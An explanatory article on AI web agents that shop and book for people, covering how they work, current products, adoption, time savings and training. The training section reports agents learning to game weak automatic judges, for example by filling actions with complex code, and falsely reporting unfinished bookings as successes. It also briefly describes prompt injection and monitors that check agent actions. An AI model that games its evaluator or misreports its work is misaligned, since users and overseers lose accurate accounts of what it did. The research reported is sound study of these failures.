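# Web agents that buy and book for people, and how reliable they are

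## What a web agent is and how it runs an errand

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person by reading web pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. The person describes the result they want in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps on websites built for human visitors. By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Perplexity each offered the public at least one product that could handle some or all of a purchase or booking.

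A chatbot asked to "find me a room in Lisbon" replies with text, and the person then books the room on a hotel's site. A web agent may use the same underlying model, but the model's output also controls a browser. A fixed script operates a browser too, but a programmer has written every click in advance, so the script tends to fail when the site's owner moves a button. A price-comparison site gathers and sorts sellers' offers, then sends the visitor to the seller's own checkout to buy. These boundaries are not perfectly sharp. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use a direct connection to another company's software instead of the browser where one exists, so only part of an errand may take place on web pages.

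### The loop

Suppose a person wants a hotel room in Lisbon for the nights of Friday 14 and Saturday 15 May 2027, with free cancellation, for no more than €300 in total. The person types this into the agent's chat box and adds "book it".

The software around the model, called the harness, adds to the person's request the developer's standing rules, a list of available actions and often some stored facts about the person, such as a name or home address. It then opens a page and passes the contents to the model in one or more forms. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it, but only the part in view. The page code, the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page, is exact but long and mostly irrelevant to the errand. The accessibility tree, a shorter outline that browsers produce for screen readers, gives each control a role and a name ("button, Search"; "text field,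 Check-in date"), but a calendar may be close to useless in this form if the site's developers never labelled its squares.

From this observation the model chooses one next action, or a short series of them. It has only a few to choose from: click, type, scroll, choose from a menu, press a key, go to an address, switch tabs, go back or wait. It can also ask the person a question or declare the task finished. A decision such as "choose 14 May" then has to be turned into a click on the right square of the calendar, a step researchers call grounding. A model that works from screenshots gives screen coordinates, while one that works from the page code or the accessibility tree names an element.

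The harness carries out the action and returns a new observation, and the loop starts again. This feedback is the agent's main advantage over a script. If a cookie banner has covered the search button, the banner appears in the next screenshot and the model can close it. The new observation is also the only way the model can tell whether a click had any effect.

The loop ends when the model judges the task complete, when it hands the task back because it can't or isn't allowed to take the next step, or when the harness stops it at a limit on steps or time. The model can judge wrongly and report an unfinished task as done, which Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists as a possible mistake. A wrong result that the agent reports as a success is a silent error, and often the only way to find it is to read the trajectory, the step-by-step record of what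 the agent saw, decided and did.

### The hotel errand, step by step

In the first turns of the loop, the agent fills in the search form. It types "Lisbon", opens the calendar and picks 14 May for arrival and 16 May for departure, because a two-night stay ends on the morning of the 16th. If it picked the 15th, the second date in the request, it would book only one night.

The results page lists hotels by nightly price, so the agent has to double each figure for the two-night stay and check for taxes. It opens a hotel that offers the same room for €124 a night with no refund or €141 a night with free cancellation until 11 May. Two nights at the refundable rate cost €282, and a city tax of €8 brings the total to €290, which is within the limit. The non-refundable rate would total €256 and rank higher on a list sorted by price, but it breaks the instruction because it doesn't allow free cancellation.

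The agent selects the refundable rate, fills in the guest's name, email address and telephone number, leaves the boxes for breakfast and insurance empty, and arrives at a page with fields for a card and a button marked "Complete booking". Clicking that button is the committing step. Before then, the person can abandon the errand by closing the tab, having given the site only some personal details. Afterwards, there is a reservation in the person's name. If somebody notices a mistake by 11 May, the refundable rate allows the person to cancel for free. After that date, cancelling costs money.

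After clicking to book, an agent should also read the confirmation page. The page lists the dates, rate, total and booking number, and a careful agent checks these against the request before it reports success.

### The harness and the browser

The model only outputs a description of an action. The harness carries out the action in the browser and also sets many of the limits on what the agent can do. According to Anthropic's installation guide, anyone who installs Claude in Chrome, an extension for Google's browser, has to give it permission to read the text of pages and to control the browser by clicking, typing and taking screenshots. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes an automatic mode in which a classifier, a separate model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, compares each action with the person's original request and blocks those that do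 not match. Meta has gone further in separating acting from checking. Its *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a second agent, Sentinel, which runs on the same machine as the Muse agent and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet.

The harness can also keep private information from the model. When ChatGPT's remote browser reaches a login page, the person types the password into a secure form that feeds the browser directly, and OpenAI states that the model never sees it. Because harnesses differ, two products built on the same model can behave quite differently, so a test result applies to the combination of model and harness.

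What an agent can reach also depends on whose browser it uses. In the person's own browser, it can use the person's logins. According to Google, its AI model Gemini can reach every site the user can when it works in desktop Chrome, and it can use saved passwords with permission. ChatGPT can also work in a person's regular Chrome, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. For the hotel errand, this may mean a member's discount and an address already on file. But the agent can also reach the person's email and other accounts, so prompt injection, where the agent mistakes text on a page for instructions from its user, can do more harm.

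A remote browser runs on the company's computers and starts with no cookies, saved passwords or signed-in accounts. It can keep working after the person closes their laptop, but it has to stop and ask whenever a site requires a login. OpenAI also warns that a page that opens normally in a person's own browser may block the remote one. Some products combine the two arrangements. The ChatGPT desktop app contains a browser that runs on the user's machine but keeps its own logins, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, can start in the user's Chrome and may move to a remote browser if the user switches the computer off. An errand that needs a login would then stop at the next sign-in page.

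### From simulated shops to products

Early research kept agents away from real shops, so they could not spend anyone's money. In *World of Bits* (2017), by Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, agents used only a mouse and keyboard to do small tasks on miniature web pages, such as picking a date from a calendar. *WebShop* (2022), by Yao, Chen and colleagues, tested whether models could find and buy the item that matched a written request in a simulated shop with 1.18 million real product listings. The best model succeeded on 29% of the test requests, compared with 59% for human experts. *Mind2Web* (2023), by Deng, Gu and colleagues, used 137 real websites but tested models on saved copies, where they had to predict the next action that a person had taken.

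Consumer products followed quickly. Google showed a research prototype called Project Mariner in December 2024. On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator to US subscribers on its Pro plan. Operator worked from screenshots in a remote browser. In July 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October.

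Most agents of that generation have been discontinued. OpenAI folded Operator into a new product, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025, according to the release notes for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). ChatGPT agent is no longer available either, and OpenAI directs its former users to ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks. OpenAI discontinued Atlas on 9 August 2026, the date it had set in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Google launched auto browse, a feature that lets Gemini operate Chrome, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). It closed Project Mariner that May. Scores that Operator and ChatGPT agent earned in 2025 therefore describe products that are no longer available.

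### The products of December 2026 at checkout

The current products differ most in what they may do at the committing step. Anthropic sets the strictest limits. Claude in Chrome, which comes with every paid Claude plan, has three approval modes, ranging from asking before each action to never asking. Claude may not make a purchase, create an account or handle credit card data in any of these modes, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. On the hotel errand, it could find the room and, with permission, enter the guest's details, but the person would have to type the card number and press the button.

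Google's auto browse is also designed to hand control to the user for steps such as payment, but Google does not guarantee that it will. Google tells users that Gemini "may ask you to take over" to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or open an account. In the same guidance, Google lists an unauthorised purchase among the mistakes Gemini could make and holds the user responsible for the result. A separate Google service watches the price of a chosen product and offers to buy it through Google Pay when the price falls. For that service, Google promises that the user will always review the purchase first. In July 2026, the trade site PPC Land reported that Gemini Spark was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

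OpenAI and Meta let the agent pay once the user has agreed. ChatGPT's remote browser, available to paying subscribers above the cheapest plan, asks for confirmation in the chat before it books or pays, although OpenAI warns that the browser still cannot complete the transaction steps on some sites. The ability to pay is recent, as OpenAI said when the feature launched in July 2026 that the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments.

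Meta's Muse, launched in the United States in September 2026, also checks with the person before buying. It pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. If a shop does not accept Link, the wallet issues a single-use card number that covers only the approved purchase, Stripe says, so a later mistake by the agent should not cause further charges on that card. Amazon blocked Muse from its store the month it launched (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*).

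Perplexity's Comet asks permission before it logs in to an account or makes a purchase, according to *Perplexity's Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*, a Hans India report on changes made in late 2025. Perplexity says its Instant Buy button sends an order to participating merchants with the customer's saved details, so the customer doesn't have to fill in the merchant's checkout form.

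Amazon lets its assistant do the most. In May 2026 it merged two assistants, Rufus and Alexa+, into Alexa for Shopping, according to its article *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). One function fills a cart for the customer to review. Another, Buy for Me, which Amazon first tested with some of its US customers, orders from other retailers' sites using the main address and credit card on file, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). A third, Auto-Buy, automatically buys a product once it falls to a target price, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). The customer consents when setting that price, perhaps weeks before the order. This works for one known product in one shop, but a target price alone cannot express the conditions of the hotel errand, which include a cancellation rule, two dates and a total that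 includes tax.

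## What delegating purchases and bookings saves and costs

A person who delegates an errand still has to describe what they want, answer the agent's questions, approve the payment and check the result. Delegation saves time only if these tasks, plus any time spent on failed attempts, take less time than doing the errand by hand.

### The case for delegation

Delegating makes the most sense for errands that are long, dull and easy to describe. In the hotel example, the person could state every condition in a sentence or two. Checking those conditions by hand at ten hotels, at two minutes each, takes 20 minutes, and many people would give up well before the tenth. An agent can check all ten while the person does something else. Testers of Google's auto browse used it to schedule appointments and fill in tedious forms, according to Bloomberg. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed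 to book trips* also lists comparing flight prices across dates and getting quotes from contractors, which can mean typing the same details into one form after another.

A more patient search can also save money. One of the test errands in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) is an order for a $62 set of candles. The product page shows no discount, but the cart page shows a code for 15% off, worth $9.30. A hurried shopper or a careless agent could easily miss the code, so an order meets the test's goal only if it uses it.

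Other errands need little effort but a lot of waiting. A fare may drop next week, or a fully booked dentist may have a free slot when another patient cancels. Checking a fare twice a day for two weeks, at a minute each time, takes 28 minutes and interrupts a person 28 times, and they can still miss a price that falls and rises again overnight. ChatGPT Work, Muse and Gemini Spark can all monitor flight prices, according to Fox News' *8 seriously annoying tasks you can hand off to an AI agent* (2026). With a cancelled appointment, getting the slot matters more than saving time, because a person who isn't watching the calendar may never get it.

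People who find websites hard to use may gain the most from delegating. Someone who can't control a mouse precisely or read small print could instead use a chat box to describe what they want to buy or book. An agent that works from screenshots may be able to pick a date on a calendar that a screen reader can't read because it isn't labelled.

The evidence for this benefit is limited. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) uses data on 31 million customers of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, and finds that older customers were among the most likely to adopt its built-in assistant, Wendao. But age is a poor proxy for disability, and customers used Wendao mainly to explore, well before they placed an order. Tourist attractions accounted for 42% of requests. People who can't read a hotel's page will also struggle to check the agent's booking, so they are more likely to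 miss an error that the agent doesn't report.

### What people ask agents to do

The most detailed usage data come from Perplexity's Comet browser. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 100,000 people who used Comet's agent between July and October 2025 and sorted their requests by topic. Shopping made up 10.0% of requests and travel 6.7%, together about one request in six. Productivity (36%) and learning (21%) were larger. Most of the researchers worked for Perplexity.

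Far fewer people asked the agent to complete a purchase or booking:

| Type of errand | Share of all agent requests | Requests of this type that included a search | Requests of this type that included a purchase or booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 8.94% | 71.9% | under 5% |
| Services | 1.03% | 54.5% | 20.2% |
| Flights and transport | 2.73% | 93.4% | 9.5% |
| Lodging | 1.83% | 92.9% | 5.5% |
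| Restaurants | 0.38% | 73.8% | 25.0% |

Yang and colleagues list only tasks that appear in more than 5% of requests of a given type, and buying goods is not on their list. Even if it made up just under 5% of requests about goods, purchases and bookings of all five types would total only about 1.1% of the agent's requests. But one in five requests about goods included adding something to the cart, and some of those users presumably placed the order themselves after the agent had prepared it.

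The figures cover everything people asked for, including requests the agent failed to complete. The labels came from an automatic classifier that matched a reference set on 81% of tasks, so the smallest percentages are rough. The users were early adopters of a 2025 product. Travel made up a larger share of people's first requests than of their requests overall. The agent may have disappointed them, or people may just book trips less often than they write emails.

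OpenAI's early experience was also discouraging. ChatGPT agent reached four million weekly users around its launch in July 2025, about 11% of active paying subscribers at the time, according to The Information. A few months later it had fewer than one million. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* attributes the fall to people not knowing what the product was for, or that it existed, and to problems with speed, reliability and security. Demand for agents in general has since grown. The Next Web (2026) put weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at roughly eight million by mid-July 2026, with more than a million of them using it for work other than software, but these figures are weak evidence about shopping.

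### Why many people won't let an agent pay

In surveys, people are less comfortable with agents making purchases than with agents helping them shop. In a Visa survey reported in Chain Store Age's *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents*, 58% of US consumers were comfortable with an agent comparing prices and 55% with it applying discounts, but only 38% with it completing a purchase. Six in ten would require the agent to get their approval before spending any amount.

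Other surveys give very different numbers, mostly because their questions differ. The advertising agency Croud found that 69% of Americans were open to AI purchasing on their behalf (MediaPost, *Study: 69% Of Americans Open To AI Purchasing On Their Behalf*, 2026), but people who are open to the idea may still want to approve every order. In research by the consultancy Accenture, only one consumer in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without approval (Hale, *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, 2026). In the same research, 74% claimed to trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend, which suggests that answers about trust in general don't reliably predict what people will let an agent buy.

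People hold back for several reasons, most directly to keep control of their own money. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) describes European research which found that people were comfortable taking advice from AI, but most were not ready to let an agent control their money. The size of the purchase may also matter. PYMNTS's *Visa Says Payment Choice Keeps High-Value Shoppers at Checkout* describes consumers who would delegate other shopping tasks but hesitate to give AI full authority over a $300 purchase, which is about the price of the hotel room in Lisbon.

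Some shoppers also doubt that agents serve their interests, according to MediaPost's *Horizon: Shoppers Skeptical That AI Agents Act In Their Best Interest* (2026). They have some reason for caution, since FF News reports that nearly half of the Gen Z and millennial users of AI shopping assistants had bought things on the AI's recommendation that they would not otherwise have considered. Some of those purchases may have been worthwhile, but an assistant that saves time can still increase spending. Privacy is another concern. In a Visa survey, roughly 85% of American respondents thought it important to see what data companies collect about their shopping and to be able to change or delete it.

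People may become less reluctant to delegate as they gain experience with AI. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, finds that this experience helps predict who will hand over control first, and that people hand it over a step at a time. Much of this research comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results, especially Visa, which is building payment tools for agents. But the Comet data, which record behaviour, are consistent with these findings and show that people delegated searching far more readily than buying.

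### Speed and price

Agents have become faster. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a new model in the second half of 2026, OpenAI reports that Astra and an updated harness together finish tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did in the existing product. At that rate, a ten-minute errand would take a little over five minutes.

OpenAI also claims that Astra can do many time-consuming life tasks "faster than you can", but the evidence for this is weaker. According to a footnote, the times come from the demonstration runs shown on the page, which OpenAI presumably chose because they went well. OpenAI also estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, and that GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. Those tasks are much longer than a typical booking, so the estimates don't show how long an errand would take.

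An agent that is no faster than the person can still be useful if they can turn their attention to something else while it works.

Most consumers pay for agents through a subscription that limits how much they can use them. Google allows 20 auto browse requests a day on its AI Pro plan and 200 on the more expensive Ultra plan. Developers pay by the token, a small chunk of text or image data. Astra costs $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes. If an errand takes 40 turns of the loop, and the model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 200 in each turn, reading pages would cost $3.20 and writing $0.40. The total would be $3.60, before any separate rate for material the model has already read. A faster mode runs up to twice as fast for twice the price.

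A cheaper agent can also be a false economy, because it may fail more often. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports a Visa test in which 22 agents each tried 15 times to buy a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. The five most expensive agents succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the five cheapest.

### What hands-on tests found

Journalists who tested these agents have had mixed results. In December 2025, The Verge tested several AI browsers and found that none could reliably perform complex tasks, according to The Decoder. In August 2026, Tom's Guide's *I let ChatGPT, Gemini, and Alexa shop my kids' back-to-school supplies* found that only one of the three assistants got the shopping right. These tests are small and the products change every few months, so the results can show what goes wrong but are a poor guide to how often it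 happens.

In *ChatGPT peut faire les courses à votre place*, a French test published in November, Grumiaux (2026) had ChatGPT fill an online supermarket basket. It made no errors, but Grumiaux questioned whether the time saved was worth the preparation, the permissions and the amount of the usage quota the errand consumed. People buy many of the same groceries every week, so some of the preparation can be reused. If it took 20 minutes and served for ten orders, it would add two minutes to each.

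Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, found the agent Instinct extremely useful for managing email and tracking flights, but worried about privacy. The access that saves the user typing also exposes more of their private life. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try two agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents often couldn't do what people expected and were poor at recognising their own limits.

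The Visa test suggests that delegating a purchase also takes effort, because the shopper has to explain what they want. An AI agent played the shopper, with a list of needs such as a 30-day return window and compatibility with a child's games console. It volunteered only some of them, and the shopping agent had to ask for the rest. Across all 22 shopping agents the success rate was about 57%, and the two best reached 82%. Some agents bought the wrong product and others failed to suggest anything suitable, and whether delegation is worthwhile depends heavily on which of these happens.

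### The break-even calculation

The expected time that a delegated errand takes from the person is:

briefing + checking + f × (time lost + doing it by hand) + e × (cost of a silent error)

Here f is the share of attempts that visibly fail, leaving the person to do the errand, and e is the share that end in a silent error. The person briefs the agent and checks its work every time, but faces the other work and expense only when something goes wrong.

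This example uses assumed figures. An errand takes 15 minutes by hand, while delegating it takes 2 minutes to brief the agent and 2 to check the result. A visible failure wastes 5 minutes, after which the person spends 15 minutes doing the errand by hand. Silent errors occur in 2% of attempts and take 60 minutes each to put right. If a quarter of attempts visibly fail, delegating takes an average of 2 + 2 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.02 × 60 = 10.2 minutes, which saves nearly 5 minutes. If two-thirds fail, it takes about 18.5 minutes, which is longer than doing the errand by hand. Delegation breaks even at a visible failure rate of 49%.

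The next table starts from the case with a 25% failure rate and doubles one input at a time.

| Input doubled | Minutes if delegated | Minutes by hand | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 15 | 4.8 |
| Briefing, to 4 minutes | 12.2 | 15 | 2.8 |
| Checking, to 4 minutes | 12.2 | 15 | 2.8 |
| Time lost per failure, to 10 minutes | 11.45 | 15 | 3.55 |
| Visible failure rate, to 50% | 15.2 | 15 | −0.2 |
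| Silent error rate, to 4% | 11.4 | 15 | 3.6 |
| Cost of a silent error, to 120 minutes | 11.4 | 15 | 3.6 |
| Time by hand, to 30 minutes | 13.95 | 30 | 16.05 |

The time saved depends most on the length of the errand. Delegating a 30-minute errand saves more than three times as much time as delegating a 15-minute one. A five-minute errand isn't worth delegating even to an agent that never visibly fails, because briefing the agent, checking its work and dealing with the occasional silent error take 5.2 minutes. Of the factors that depend on the agent, the visible failure rate has the largest effect when doubled.

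Silent errors look minor in the table only because it assumes that they happen 2% of the time and that each one wastes an hour. A wrong booking at the €256 non-refundable rate could be far worse. If losing that money is as bad for the person as losing five hours, the total rises to 15 minutes and the saving disappears. The total also depends heavily on the mix of silent and visible failures. At the 57% success rate in the Visa results, with the other assumptions unchanged, delegating would take about 21 minutes if half of the failures were wrong purchases that the person's check missed, but less than 13 if every failure were visible.

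Spending two minutes checking each errand saves time overall if it prevents a 60-minute mistake more than once in 30 errands. A glance may be enough for a cheap item with free returns, but the person should read every line of a booking for a non-refundable room.

The formula applies only if the person does something else while the agent works. If they watch a whole three-minute run, the total rises from 10.2 to 13.2 minutes, and a ten-minute run raises it to 20.2. Approval prompts similarly add time if they keep the person near the screen. The formula also leaves out money. At $3.60 an errand, saving 4.8 minutes is worthwhile only for someone who values their time at more than $45 an hour. But the formula undervalues errands that involve waiting, because it omits the benefit of getting a discount the person would have missed or an appointment they could not otherwise have got.

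## How web agents are trained

A general-purpose AI model can explain how to book a hotel room but often fails when it has to book one in a browser. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 32% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test of 300 errands on live websites. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained it further in two stages. It completed 47% of the tasks after the first stage, in which it imitated recorded errands, and 67% after the second, in which it practised on live websites and earned a reward for each success.

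The second stage uses reinforcement learning. Most published methods for training web agents use imitation, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence. The companies behind the strongest agents reveal little about their training, so most of the detailed evidence comes from smaller open models.

### Imitating recorded errands

Imitation learning usually starts from trajectories that ended in success. Developers split each one into steps and turn every step into an exercise: given the request, the history so far and the current page, predict the next action in the recording. On the hotel errand, one exercise would show the calendar with 14 May already selected for arrival, and the correct answer would be a click on the 16th. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to maximise

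sum over all steps t of log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is everything the agent has seen and done up to step t, aₜ is the recorded action, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model assigns to that action.

People can record the trajectories, but this is slow and expensive, so developers often use a stronger model as the teacher. Microsoft's Fara1.5 models, released in June 2026, were trained this way. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempt a large number of tasks. They kept an attempt only if automatic checks found that it was correct and reasonably efficient, and that the model had consulted the user where it should. They also barred the teacher from skipping parts of a website by writing a complicated web address, because a smaller model would struggle to copy this and would not learn to use the page.

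The largest Fara1.5 model completed 72.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, compared with 83.4% for its teacher. Awadallah and colleagues treat the teacher's score as an approximate ceiling for a student trained to imitate it. Recordings of successful attempts also mostly lack mistakes, so a student that clicks the wrong date may land on a page unlike any it has trained on. Training on more successes doesn't necessarily help. When Yang, Wu and colleagues had an agent keep imitating its own successful attempts, its success rate on live websites fell below 30%. The success rate of an agent that started from the same point but used reinforcement learning rose above 50%.

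### Learning from success and failure

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts errands itself and each attempt earns a reward. The aim is to find the parameters θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

where τ is a trajectory that the agent produces with those parameters, R(τ) is its reward, and E is the average over tasks and over the different ways an attempt can turn out. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, J is simply the agent's success rate on the training tasks.

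Nobody tells the agent which actions were right, so it has to learn by comparing attempts. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation, the agent tries the same task several times, and each attempt receives a score known as its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

If two of five attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of +1.22 and each failure −0.82. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, the rewards are all the same and the agent learns nothing from the group.

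In the basic version of this method, every action in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the agent picks the wrong departure date at step 4 of the hotel errand but does everything else correctly, training discourages all of its actions equally. If it browses the hotel's photo gallery unnecessarily but still makes the right booking, training encourages the browsing too.

The problem grows with the length of the task. Suppose the wrong date always ruins a 20-step booking, and each of the other 19 steps has an independent 3% chance of ruining it. An agent that picks the right date will still fail 44% of the time, and in most of those cases training will discourage the correct click. With 40 steps, it will fail 70% of the time. The agent can still learn to choose the right date, because that date leads to more successes than the wrong one, but it needs many more attempts when the task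 is longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, identifies this weaker reward signal as the reason that assigning credit to individual steps has become a central problem in training.

Researchers have proposed several ways to assign credit to individual actions more precisely. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an action more credit if the model considers it more likely after learning that the attempt succeeded. A detour through the photo gallery should get little extra credit this way. But estimates for single steps can also mislead, because the outcome depends on what happens later. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a step's own score less weight when later events explain most of the variation in results. This method outperformed the alternatives in three simulated environments, including the WebShop store.

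### Practice on live websites

OpenWebRL, published in June 2026, shows how the two stages fit together. In the imitation stage, a much larger Qwen model attempted thousands of tasks four times each. The researchers selected 412 successful trajectories from 70 websites, the shortest for each task, for the small model to imitate. They then gave the small model about 2,200 different tasks to attempt on live websites, in groups of five attempts. Each attempt could take up to 15 steps at first and up to 30 later. Training produced about 54,000 attempts in all.

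A live website doesn't report whether an attempt has succeeded, so the researchers used another model, GPT-4.1, as a judge. It received the task, the agent's final answer, a list of the agent's actions and three recent screenshots, and judged the attempt a success or a failure. A success scored 1. A failure, or an attempt that ran out of steps, scored 0, and repeatedly issuing commands that the browser could not read scored −1. A typical training run needed 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545. The researchers also trained a smaller judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts, and the agent trained with that judge was almost as good.

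The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on three sets of live websites. DeepShop consists entirely of shopping tasks.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Larger teacher model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 52.6 | 60.2 | 74.1 | 66.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 63.7 |
| DeepShop | 33.3 | 48.7 | 64.0 | 56.7 |

The small model outperformed its teacher on all three tests, which imitation alone probably would not have achieved. But it still needed the imitation stage, because an agent that almost never completes a task has few successes to learn from during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the hardest Online-Mind2Web tasks by 22.3 points when it started from the imitation-trained model, and by only 2.3 points when it started from the original one.

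A version first trained to imitate 1,900 trajectories did worse after reinforcement learning than the version trained to imitate 412. The larger set was also less carefully chosen, so the number of trajectories may not be the only reason.

The agent's average attempt also shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9. The agent normally keeps only the latest screenshot, so it can recall a price from five pages earlier only if it wrote the price down in its reasoning. In a version limited to 15 steps per attempt during training, removing the earlier reasoning cut success on Online-Mind2Web from 65.0% to 41.3%.

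### Practice on synthetic websites

In *WebFactory* (March 2026), Fan, Shi and colleagues trained a web agent without using the live web. They used AI coding agents to build ten websites, including a shop, a hotel booking site and a flight booking site. The sites have no bot checks, and the agent starts each task already logged in. The researchers recorded an OpenAI model's trajectories on these sites, then used them to train a small model, QwenVL2.5-3B, with reinforcement learning.

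WebFactory also differs from OpenWebRL in rewarding each step that matches the recorded action, such as a click on the same button. This largely avoids the problem of one reward at the end, but it penalises an agent that finds a different route to the same result.

The researchers tested the trained model on 90 live tasks, 30 each on Amazon, Airbnb and Booking. It completed 53.4%, compared with 20.4% for the same model before training. The 95% confidence intervals, 43.0–63.5% and 13.0–30.0%, do not overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. A similar model trained on human-annotated data completed 37.0%. But the researchers chose live sites that corresponded to three of their synthetic ones, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar kinds of website. In the 24 hours before the test, they also checked by hand that every task was possible. The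 result isn't directly comparable with OpenWebRL's 67%, because the models and tasks differ.

Fara1.5 provides further evidence that skills learned on copies of websites can transfer to the live sites. Awadallah and colleagues copied four real websites, including Apple's and GitHub's, and trained a model on the copies. The model's success rate on the live sites was 83.4%, compared with 73.4% for a model trained only on data from unrelated sites.

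Developers can reset a synthetic site after every attempt and check the result directly in its database. In Fara1.5's synthetic environments, a program compares the database before and after each attempt, and a model judges whether the agent made the changes the task required and no others. This should reveal an unwanted breakfast or insurance policy in a booking, even if the agent never mentions it. But the agent meets only the difficulties that the site's builders included. Live sites also have advertisements, slow pages, pop-ups and layouts that change without notice, and an agent that has never practised with these may not know how to recover.

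### The step agents practise least

An agent in training can search for a hotel thousands of times without doing much harm, but it can't place thousands of real orders. If each of OpenWebRL's 54,000 training attempts had ended in a €290 booking, they would have cost about €15.7 million. Both shopping tasks that OpenWebRL gives as examples end when the agent adds a product to the cart. WebFactory's synthetic shop has a checkout, but its published examples of tasks on live websites end with a filled cart, an open listing or a selected room.

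Fara1.5's training data excluded real purchases. During data collection, a second model played the user and answered the teacher model's questions. If a question on a live website concerned a real checkout, a new account or the final step of a booking, the software stopped the attempt and discarded it. The Fara1.5 models could therefore practise completing such actions only on synthetic sites, which supplied about 13% of the training data. Most of the six areas these sites covered, such as email and calendars, had nothing to do with shopping. The mid-sized model did worst on the marketplace site, completing 56% of new tasks, compared with an average of 72% across all six.

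These models do practise stopping before they commit the user to anything. The earlier Fara-7B learned never to take an irreversible step. Fara1.5 learned to fill in the details it has, ask for any that are missing and submit the form only with the user's permission. This is sensible, but an agent that always stops before the payment page gets no experience of what comes after it, such as a declined card or a last-minute price change. Commercial developers may have trained their agents on more checkouts in private, but the published work suggests that agents get the least realistic practice at the final step of a purchase or booking, where mistakes do the most harm.

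### When the reward is wrong

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward, which is only as accurate as the judge that assigns it. Suppose an agent finds no refundable room in Lisbon for under €300. If it reports this, the judge marks the task as incomplete and the reward is 0. If it books a non-refundable room and reports success, and the judge accepts 40% of such reports, the average reward is 0.4. Over thousands of attempts, training will favour the false report, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

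Many automatic judges accept failed attempts often enough to matter for training. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared automatic judges with human verdicts on two sets of trajectories. The standard judge for WebVoyager accepted 45% of failed attempts in one set and 60% in the other. WebJudge, the standard judge for Online-Mind2Web, accepted 22% and 40%. The researchers' own Universal Verifier accepted only 1% and 8%, but it also rejected nearly a third of the successful attempts. For training, wasting good examples this way is usually better than rewarding bad ones.

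The Universal Verifier first writes a list of requirements without seeing what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and gives them priority over the agent's account. It separately checks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the cart. Human reviewers also miss errors. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed about 17% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure.

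In one OpenWebRL attempt, the agent had to find the closest five-star dentist to the US postcode 98011. It searched in Quincy, a town with a different postcode, and confidently named a dentist 0.2 miles away. The judge rejected the answer because the screenshots showed that the search location had never changed from Quincy. A judge that relied on the agent's report could easily have accepted it.

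Two experiments from 2026 show agents learning to exploit weak judges. When Yang, Wu and colleagues used an off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, the agent's training rewards rose higher than with GPT-4.1, but its success rate on real tasks was much lower. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and earned undeserved passes. The researchers fixed this by adding a check on the style of the agent's output. Neither experiment counted silent errors on purchases, but agents that learn to exploit a judge in this way could make them.

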